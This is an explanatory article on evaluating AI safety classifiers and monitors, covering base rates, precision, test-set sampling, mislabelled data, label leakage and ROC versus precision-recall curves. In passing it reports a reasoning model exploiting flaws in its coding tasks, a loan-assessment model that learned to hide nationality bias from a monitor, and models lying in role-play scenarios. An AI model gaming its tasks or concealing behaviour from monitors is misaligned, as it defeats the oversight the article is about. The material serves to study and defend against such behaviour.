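# Choosing evaluation metrics for AI safety classifiers: rare positives, many candidates and multiple comparisons

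## Errors, thresholds and base rates

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that checks an AI system for signs of unsafe behaviour and gives a higher score the more likely its input is to be unsafe. The input can be a prompt, a response, an exchange (the prompt and response together), a model's written reasoning, or the numbers the model computes internally. AI companies use detectors to block requests for help with weapons or hacking, to pick conversations for human review and to watch for agents that misbehave. Detectors are hard to judge because unsafe cases make up a tiny share of the traffic in most of these uses, so a detector that does very well on a test set can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

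Detectors come in several designs. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify text as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads another model's chain of thought. OpenAI used GPT-4o this way to catch a frontier reasoning model exploiting flaws in its coding tasks during training.

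Some safety classifiers already run on real users' traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calls production-grade, a probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

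### From scores to errors

A detector flags a case when its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases but also flags more safe ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, found this trade-off at the level of the whole system, where stricter thresholds reduced the share of harmful prompts that got an answer but increased refusals of legitimate requests. Some detectors don't let users choose a threshold. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, returns only "safe" or "unsafe" in its native format, so its users get a single operating point.

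Once a threshold is in place, every case falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. A positive is a case that really is unsafe and a negative is a case that really is safe. Suppose that a detector reads a million exchanges, that one in 10,000 of them is unsafe, and that it flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the safe ones:

| | Unsafe (positive) | Safe (negative) |
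|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 9,999 false positives (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (misses) | 989,901 true negatives |

All the basic rates are ratios of these counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | positives ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (R) | flagged positives ÷ all positives | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
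| False positive rate, or FPR (F) | flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision | flagged positives ÷ all flagged cases | 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all cases | 989,991 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.0% |

Recall uses only the first column of the matrix, and FPR uses only the second. If positives become ten times as common but are still of the same kind, neither rate changes. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they change with the base rate even when the detector stays the same.

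A recall figure applies only to the kind of positives it was measured on. In the Jev study, the answer rate on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, stayed low across a wide range of thresholds, but on the unsafe prompts of the more challenging XSTest it climbed substantially as the threshold rose. Recall also depends on who decided which prompts are really unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent failures on public benchmarks and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts wrongly labelled unsafe, while only 3% of the apparent false alarms had a wrong label. Developers are not neutral judges of their own model's errors, but the gap between the two figures is large.

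### What a flag is worth

Recall is the fraction of unsafe exchanges that the detector flags. Whoever receives the alarms wants to know what fraction of flagged exchanges are unsafe. Bayes' rule relates the two fractions.

P(unsafe | flagged) = P(unsafe) × P(flagged | unsafe) ÷ P(flagged)

The left-hand side is precision. On the right, P(unsafe) is the base rate π and P(flagged | unsafe) is the recall R. A flag can arise in two ways, from an unsafe exchange that the detector catches, with probability πR, or from a safe one that it flags by mistake, with probability (1 − π)F. Adding the two gives P(flagged), and so

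precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The same relation is often easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged case is unsafe equal π/(1 − π) multiplied by R/F. For the detector above, R/F is 90, so a flag raises the odds of an unsafe exchange ninetyfold, but only from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

Lowering the FPR raises precision, as the next table shows for three detectors with 90% recall. The fourth column applies to the million exchanges. The fifth gives the precision the same detector would have on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

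| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | Precision on a balanced set | Accuracy at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 98.9% | 98.999% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 99.9% | 99.899% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 99.99% | 99.989% |

On the balanced test set, these three detectors look almost interchangeable, with precision between 98.9% and 99.99%. In use, the first raises 111 false alarms for every true one, and the third is right about half the time. Better recall would hardly help the first detector, because its precision would still be only 1% if it caught all 100 unsafe exchanges. When positives are this rare, at least half of the alarms will be true only if the FPR is no higher than about the base rate multiplied by the recall, which is 0.009% here.

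Accuracy is an even worse metric at this base rate, because it ranks a program that never flags anything above every detector in the table. That program misses all 100 unsafe exchanges but gets everything else right, so it is 99.99% accurate. Even the third detector is less accurate, with 110 errors (10 misses and 100 false alarms).

The absence of a flag is nearly as uninformative. Of the exchanges that the first detector does not flag, 99.999% are safe, compared with 99.99% of all exchanges.

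### The base-rate fallacy

The argument comes from computer security. People tend to ignore how rare a condition is when they judge what a positive test means. This error is called the base-rate fallacy. In 1999 and 2000 the Swedish researcher Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in computer logs. His paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

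Axelsson then imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall fell to 70%, that share would drop only to 58%. If recall stayed perfect but the FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would drop to around 2%, and he expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system.

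Axelsson's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs were assumptions. He had no good figures for real intrusions. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Even so, the field has been slow to learn the practical lesson. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

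Published error rates for guard models suggest that AI safety has the same problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations at a 9% FPR. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B was among the better balanced on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.58% and an FPR of 9.11%. Either pair of rates would give around 90,000 false alarms in the million exchanges and a precision of about 0.1%.

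That is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because benchmarks often include safe cases that resemble unsafe ones, and ordinary traffic is easier to classify. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, it flagged 14% of harmless security questions that look like attacks but only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. An FPR of 0.3% would still produce about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

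The Constitutional Classifiers figure is far lower. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges, including both true and false alarms. The FPR on that traffic is therefore at most about 0.05%, which is very good by the standards above. But if one exchange in 10,000 were unsafe, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, so precision could not exceed 20%.

### What to settle before choosing a metric

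The right metric for a detector depends on what happens after it flags something, what counts as one case, how common positives are and how serious the errors are.

The detector's output may be used to block an answer, send a conversation to a reviewer, open an investigation into a user or estimate how often something happens. A block affects the user immediately, so the FPR on ordinary traffic sets the limit. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so they need high precision among the cases they can get through. Accusing a person requires much higher precision than sending an exchange to another program for a second check, which is why the probe in Anthropic's system can pass on 5.5% of traffic. The probe also raises the proportion of unsafe exchanges at the next stage. If it missed nothing in the running example, the larger classifier would receive 100 unsafe exchanges among 55,000, or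 one in 550. A team that has not picked a threshold and only wants to know which of two detectors ranks cases better may use summary measures such as AUROC and AUPRC.

Counting the first detector's flags would give an estimate that 1% of exchanges are unsafe, a hundred times the true rate. If the recall (R) and FPR (F) are known exactly, the correction (flag rate − F) / (R − F) recovers the true rate of 0.01%. But if the true FPR is 1% and the team believes it is 0.99%, the corrected estimate is about twice the true rate.

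The base rate can change severalfold depending on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit. If a detector has an FPR of 0.1% per exchange and errors are independent, a harmless user who has 100 exchanges in a week has about a 10% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. An FPR that is acceptable per exchange may therefore be too high per user. For the same reason, results from an evaluation that labels whole conversations cannot be compared with results from one that labels single messages.

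The base rate has to come from the traffic where the detector will run. One in 10,000 is a plausible order of magnitude, going by OpenAI's figure for messages, but it is too high for some harms. IT Brief UK reported that in five months OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents had covered tens of millions of task records and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and no alerts at the highest severity.

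*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes treating benchmark results as conditional probabilities and multiplying them by how often each kind of request occurs in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Such estimates are rough, and OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can substantially change the reported numbers. Calculating precision over a range of base rates is safer. The first detector's precision would be about 8% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.09% at 1 in 100,000.

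The harm from false positives and misses varies by domain, and developers have differed on which error to prioritize avoiding. When choosing thresholds for their cyber probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted the many false positives it expected because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also made each false positive less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

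In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. That number alone doesn't show whether recall fell, because a less sensitive classifier would also produce fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

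## Building a test set when unsafe cases are rare

A team that labels 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges from the running example will find about one that is unsafe, so it would have to label about a million to find 100. Teams therefore usually collect the two classes separately. They get positives from red-teamers (people who attack the system on purpose), past incidents or a language model prompted to write them. They get negatives from ordinary traffic or existing collections of harmless prompts. The share of positives in the test set is then an arbitrary choice, often one half.

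### Which metrics survive separate sampling

Recall and FPR each use only one class, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. AUROC doesn't depend on it either, because it is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting as half. Adding negatives makes the AUROC estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. But with 20 positives, most of the noise soon comes from those 20, however many negatives the team adds.

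Precision, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall) all mix the two classes. On a test set with an artificial share of positives, they have to be reweighted to the real base rate π. Each positive counts once and each negative counts w times, where

w = (number of positives ÷ number of negatives) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose a test set has 200 positives and 3,000 negatives, and a detector flags 180 of the positives and 3 of the negatives. The raw precision is 180/183, or 98.4%, and F1 is 0.94. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the weight w on each negative is about 667, so the three false alarms count as 2,000. Precision falls to 8.3% and F1 to 0.15. AUPRC needs the same correction at every threshold along its curve.

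Reweighting removes the bias, but the corrected precision in this example is still noisy because it depends on just three false alarms. Precision would have been 12% with two false alarms and 6% with four. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, which puts precision between 3% and 30% even if the recall of 90% is exactly right.

The argument also assumes that separate sampling changes only the proportions of the two classes, so the cases within each class must still resemble the ones the detector will meet. Negatives that look like attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but they need their own FPR, which the team can weight by their share of traffic. The prompted Gemini classifier had an FPR of 14% on security questions that look like attacks and 0.3% on ordinary prompts. If attack-like questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, its overall FPR would be about 0.44%,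 but a test set with equal numbers of both would give 7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of the first version of Anthropic's jailbreak defence that measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai and separately on harmless chemistry questions, where the classifiers' false positives were more noticeable.

Positives can be unrepresentative too. If a team searches its logs with a detector and labels whatever it flags, the test set will contain only positives that the detector can catch. The detector's recall on them will be close to 100%, even if it misses most of the unsafe cases in the logs.

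### How many cases are enough

A detector that catches 18 of 20 positives has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be much lower. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval gives the range of true recall reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower end is the recall at which the chance of catching 18 or more of the 20 is 2.5%, and its upper end is the recall at which the chance of catching 18 or fewer is 2.5%.

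| Positives caught | 95% exact interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on small samples. If a detector gets 18 of 20 cases right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it makes no errors, the interval has zero width.

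Tests often produce no false alarms, and the number of negatives then determines an upper bound on the FPR. If the true FPR is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − F)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when F is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. So zero false alarms in n negatives shows, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is below about 3/n. A claim that the FPR is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the same claim would need about 4,700 or 6,300 negatives.

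To show that the FPR is below 0.009%, the level at which half the alarms in the running example are true, a team needs to test about 33,000 negatives without a false alarm. The detector's true FPR also has to be well below the claimed bound, or the detector will probably fail the test. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 negatives, and one with a true FPR of 0.01% has a 74% chance. All of these bounds hold only if the team fixed the threshold before it looked at the negatives.

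They also assume that the cases are independent, which near-duplicates are not. One attack template or one generating prompt can produce hundreds of test items, and a detector that gets one of them wrong will probably get its siblings wrong as well. For groups of m similar items, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors within a group. Take 3,000 negatives that are really 300 prompts in ten paraphrases each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 545 independent negatives, and a clean run shows only that the FPR is below about 0.55%.

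The main automated test in Sharma and colleagues' study used 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds that the classifiers had not seen in training, and the guarded model refused over 95% of them. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But all the attempts targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons. In a separate red-teaming exercise, which also used ten questions, four of the submitted attacks succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Results depend on the question, and ten is a small sample of questions. Resampling whole questions with all their attempts, instead of single attempts, would give a better confidence interval.

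### Using live traffic

Labelling tens of thousands of negatives is expensive, but a team can bound the FPR without labelling any. It runs the detector on live traffic and records q, the share of cases that it flags. Flags come from both classes, so

q = πR + (1 − π)F,

where R is recall. Since πR can't be negative, F is at most q/(1 − π), which is practically equal to q when positives are rare. Since R can't be more than 1, F is also at least (q − π)/(1 − π). A flag rate of 0.05% and a base rate of 0.01% therefore put the FPR between 0.04% and 0.05%.

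Cunningham and colleagues report the 0.05% for Anthropic's 2026 system. They contrast it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier, but most of the apparent improvement comes from differences in measurement. The 0.38% is the net increase in refusals after Anthropic added the classifiers, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. It leaves out conversations that the classifiers flagged but the model would have refused anyway, so it isn't strictly an upper bound on the FPR. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%. And the older classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the newer ones also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

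Cunningham and colleagues also give a fairer comparison, in which their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic and the new system refused 0.050%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. However, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in them at a higher rate, so a low flag rate is an improvement only if recall does not fall.

Labelling a random sample of the flagged cases gives precision directly. Suppose the detector flags 500 exchanges per million, and reviewers label 200 of these and find 30 unsafe. Precision is 15%, with an interval of 10% to 21%. The FPR is 85% of the flag rate, or about 0.043%, and the detector catches about 75 unsafe exchanges per million.

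To estimate recall, the team also needs to know how many unsafe exchanges the detector missed among the 999,500 it didn't flag. If the team labelled 3,000 of these and found no unsafe ones, it could conclude only that there are fewer than about 1,000 misses per million, so recall could still be as low as 7%. Ruling out more than 25 misses per million would take about 120,000 labels.

Sampling more heavily from high-scoring unflagged cases is more efficient than sampling all unflagged cases equally. Each labelled case is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. A two-stage system makes this easy because reviewers can sample from the exchanges that the second stage clears. In Anthropic's system, the first stage passes on about 55,000 exchanges per million, and the second stage clears nearly all of them. If reviewers labelled 3,000 of the cleared exchanges and found three unsafe,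 that would suggest the second stage misses about 54 per million. Recall would then be no more than about 58%, because the first stage also misses some unsafe exchanges. Some labels should still go to low-scoring cases, since a new kind of attack may get a very low score.

### Wrong labels

At low FPRs, a few unsafe items mislabelled as safe can badly distort a measurement. Suppose 0.5% of the items labelled safe are unsafe, and that they score like other positives. If a perfect detector, which scores every unsafe item above every safe one, flags a fraction R of the known positives, it also flags a fraction R of the mislabelled items, and these count as false alarms. Its measured FPR is therefore 0.5% × R. At a measured FPR of 0.1%, it catches only 20% of the known positives.

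Suppose 50 of 10,000 items labeled safe are actually unsafe, and a detector separates safe from unsafe items perfectly. An FPR of 0.1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to be high enough to exclude 40 of the 50 mislabeled items. If those items score like the known positives, that threshold also excludes 80% of the known positives. The detector's measured AUROC would still be 0.9975, which would barely reflect the problem.

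The opposite error is much less harmful. If 0.5% of the items labelled unsafe are really safe, the perfect detector's measured recall falls by half a percentage point.

Unsafe cases are sometimes mislabelled as benign. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight records from its test set's benign class and found that one explicitly requested software to hijack a vehicle's control system. The detector had correctly flagged this record, but the evaluation counted it as a false positive. The paper acknowledges that eight records are far too few to estimate a rate of mislabelling. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, attributes a substantial share of the model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels and concludes that its real FPR is lower than the benchmarks suggest.

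Reviewing only the cases where the detector and the label disagree biases the results, because every correction favours the detector and cases where both are wrong stay hidden. The review in *HaloGuard 1.0* attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but it covered only the model's apparent failures. A fair audit would also relabel a random sample of the cases where the detector and the label agree, and would hide the detector's verdict from the reviewers. The highest-scoring negatives are the most urgent to check, since there are few of them and they determine recall at a low FPR.

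Unlabelled traffic can serve as the negative class if the measured false positive rate (FPR) is well above the base rate of unsafe cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 0.01% of the traffic is hidden positives, which makes little difference at an FPR of 0.1%. But at a measured FPR of 0.001%, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 10%, because the threshold would have to exclude nine in ten of the hidden positives.

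### When the right label is in doubt

Relabelling works when a careful reader can tell what the right label is, which may not be possible for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Whether a statement fits that definition depends on what the model believes and wants, which a transcript doesn't establish.

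It can be hard to tell strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without intending to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Some models in deception research may be closer to the opossum, such as one that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. A harder case is a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. The model may have planned this concealment or simply picked up a habit. Finding out which requires further experiments that vary what the model believes and observe whether its behaviour changes.

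Many test sets put the model in a story and give its character a reason to lie. A model that lies in character may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because asking about realism can itself make the model notice that a scene is artificial.

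Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and call it deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answers were honest.

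Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** Examples are easier to produce, but a known falsehood also depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same trouble.
- **Take labels from the chain of thought.** A model that writes down a plan to deceive is an unambiguous positive. But any deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest".
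- **Fine-tune a known belief or a habit of lying into a model.** Training shapes what a model does, and researchers still have to check whether it believes what they intended.
- **Study deception in realistic settings, especially in agents.** Actions can contradict words, which is good evidence of a lie. But these settings also offer more innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
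- **Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise.** They might, but nobody can show it without reliable examples of the serious cases.

Labels from the chain of thought have the label error described in the previous section. If 0.5% of the responses labelled honest are deceptive but the chain of thought doesn't show it, a perfect detector will again appear to have a recall of 20% at an FPR of 0.1%, and a detector that only notices deceptive wording would look better than the perfect one.

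Later studies have labelled examples more carefully, but they haven't removed the doubt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if all ten answers agree. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer. The agreement check rules out questions the model doesn't know the answer to, but the hint could still change its belief. *AgentDecept* (2026) bases its labels on how tool-using agents behave, with separate categories for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

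In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant persona, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They do so because users see the same false content whatever the model's motive. This definition is sensible for a detector that protects users from falsehoods, but less suitable for one that has to catch a scheming model.

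Changing the metric can't compensate for a test set whose positives are mostly the wrong kind. For example, 80% of the "deceptive" examples might be role-play or reflex and only 20% strategic. A detector that catches all of the first group and none of the second has a recall of 80%. If it scores the strategic cases like honest ones, its AUROC is about 0.90. Both numbers are respectable, but the detector is useless for catching strategic deception. Reporting recall separately for each kind of positive would reveal this, if someone can tell the kinds apart.

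Doubtful labels can also make a detector look better than it is. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that about a quarter of the reports it covered used labels inferred from plausible or unreliable criteria. It estimates that unverifiable labels may inflate accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, possibly because lies and truths differ more clearly when people are assigned to tell them in an experiment than they do in real life.

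### Clues that give the label away

Sampling positives and negatives separately also risks a form of leakage. The two groups usually come from different sources, so they may differ in length, language, formatting or topic. A detector can use such a difference to classify test examples correctly and then fail in use, where the difference is absent.

An informal audit of a probe meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored illustrates this. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50, which is chance, when the auditor deleted a single tag from the prompt. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference. The auditor concluded that the probe was detecting the tag and not the model's belief. But the tag was also the model's evidence that it was being monitored. Without the tag, the model may not have held that belief, in which case a probe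 that did detect the belief would also have fallen to 0.50. A better test would give the model the same information in different words. The AUROC of 1.00 on the original prompts could not show whether the probe had learned to detect the tag or the belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a test that separates the two explanations. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, some in the default persona and some in character as, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic version, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the default prompt, so the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. They therefore made another version in which true and false answers follow the same persona prompt. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly in this version. Further tests showed that many probes tracked properties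 that only tend to accompany truth, such as how likely the model was to produce the answer or whether the answer followed instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a related weakness in probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. Those probes did not consistently rank actual lying in the model's own responses.

An easy check is to train a very simple classifier on the prompt text and see how well it does. *Probing for calibrated rare action*, a LessWrong post, did this with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a prompt but ignores their order. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, well above the limit of 0.75 that the author had set in advance for rejecting the dataset. Much of its success came from task words such as "hex" and "ascii". A probe's score on that dataset is hard to interpret, because word counts alone are enough for a high score.

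Matched pairs discourage a classifier from relying on topic or vocabulary to detect harm. For every harmful subcategory in its data, *HaloGuard 1.0* adds harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. It also includes each language in both the harmful and harmless sets so that language can't predict the label. Keeping related items together when splitting the data reduces leakage between training and test sets. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training.

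### Probes trained on one to ten positives

There may be barely enough real examples of a rare misbehaviour to train a detector, let alone test one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well probes learn from so few positives. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers to MASK prompts from those of Llama-3.3-70B. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one that included many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They repeated each comparison with ten random splits of the data.

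The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce. The table shows the average change for the five probes with the highest AUROC, measuring recall at 1% FPR.

| Task | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The extra negatives had mixed effects when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, a new kind of data. Probes trained on 1 to 10 positives gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 0.031 in recall. Adding synthetic positives written by GPT-4o mini raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 when it doubled the number of positives, but made the probes worse when it increased the number tenfold or twentyfold. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so the larger sets contained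 less new information than their size suggests.

AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR don't depend on the proportion of positives in the test set, whatever the proportion in the training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives to keep the imbalance in training from skewing these metrics, but they didn't need to. Balancing did not bias their results, but it made them noisier if it meant leaving out negatives they could have used. With 200 negatives, for example, a 1% FPR allows only two false alarms, so the threshold depends on two or three emails.

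Their selection of cases matters more. They kept only the spam and legitimate emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. This filter makes sense for testing whether a probe can find information the model has, but it removes the emails that Gemma misclassified, so recall and FPR on unfiltered email would probably be worse. The doubts about role-play also apply to the MASK results. And an FPR of 1% is far too high when positives are as rare as in the running example.

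The study shows that a handful of positives can be enough to train a useful probe on fairly easy tasks. Measuring how good the probe is takes many more. Suppose a team has only ten real positives, trains the probe on five, and finds that it catches the other five. With 95% confidence, the team could claim only that recall is above 55%.

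## Comparing rankings with ROC and precision-recall curves

Teams that compare detectors before choosing a threshold usually use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Both are computed from the same scores but can produce different rankings of the detectors, and researchers disagree about which to trust when positives are rare.

### Both curves from one list

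Suppose a detector scores ten cases, four of them unsafe. The table lists the cases from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the rates if the detector flags that case and every case above it.

| Rank | Score | Case | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | unsafe | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.90 | safe | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.82 | unsafe | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.74 | unsafe | 75% | 17% | 75% |
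| 5 | 0.61 | safe | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.55 | safe | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.43 | unsafe | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 8 | 0.30 | safe | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.21 | safe | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.08 | safe | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing. Each of the four unsafe cases moves it up by a quarter, and each of the six safe cases moves it right by a sixth. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. It has a sawtooth shape, because precision falls with every safe case and rises with the next unsafe one. If several cases share a score, no threshold can separate them, so both curves add them in a single step.

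AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The four unsafe and six safe cases in the list form 24 such pairs. The top unsafe case outscores all six safe ones, the next two outscore five each, and the last outscores three. The unsafe case scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.79. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate.

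The usual estimate of AUPRC is average precision, the mean of the precision values in the rows of the unsafe cases:

(1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.75.

If the scores are random, any set of flagged cases contains about the usual share of positives, so the chance level of AUPRC is close to the base rate when the test set is large and has many positives. In small test sets the chance level is higher, because a positive that lands at the top by luck contributes a precision of 100%. The base rate of the list is 0.4, but a random ordering of these ten cases has an expected average precision of 0.53. The difference can also matter in large test sets with few positives. With 20 positives among 200,000 cases, the chance level is about 0.00016, while the base rate is 0.0001.

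Connecting known points with straight lines is correct for a ROC curve but can greatly overestimate the area under a precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. At the only known threshold, the classifier catches 2% of the positives with no false positives. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an AUPRC of 0.50, but the correct value is 0.031. Below that threshold, each additional positive comes with about 130 negatives, so precision drops sharply at once instead of falling steadily.

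### The case for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich also proved that the two curves contain the same information. On a fixed test set, a point on either curve determines the whole confusion matrix, as long as recall is above zero. If one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. The areas under the two curves can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross.

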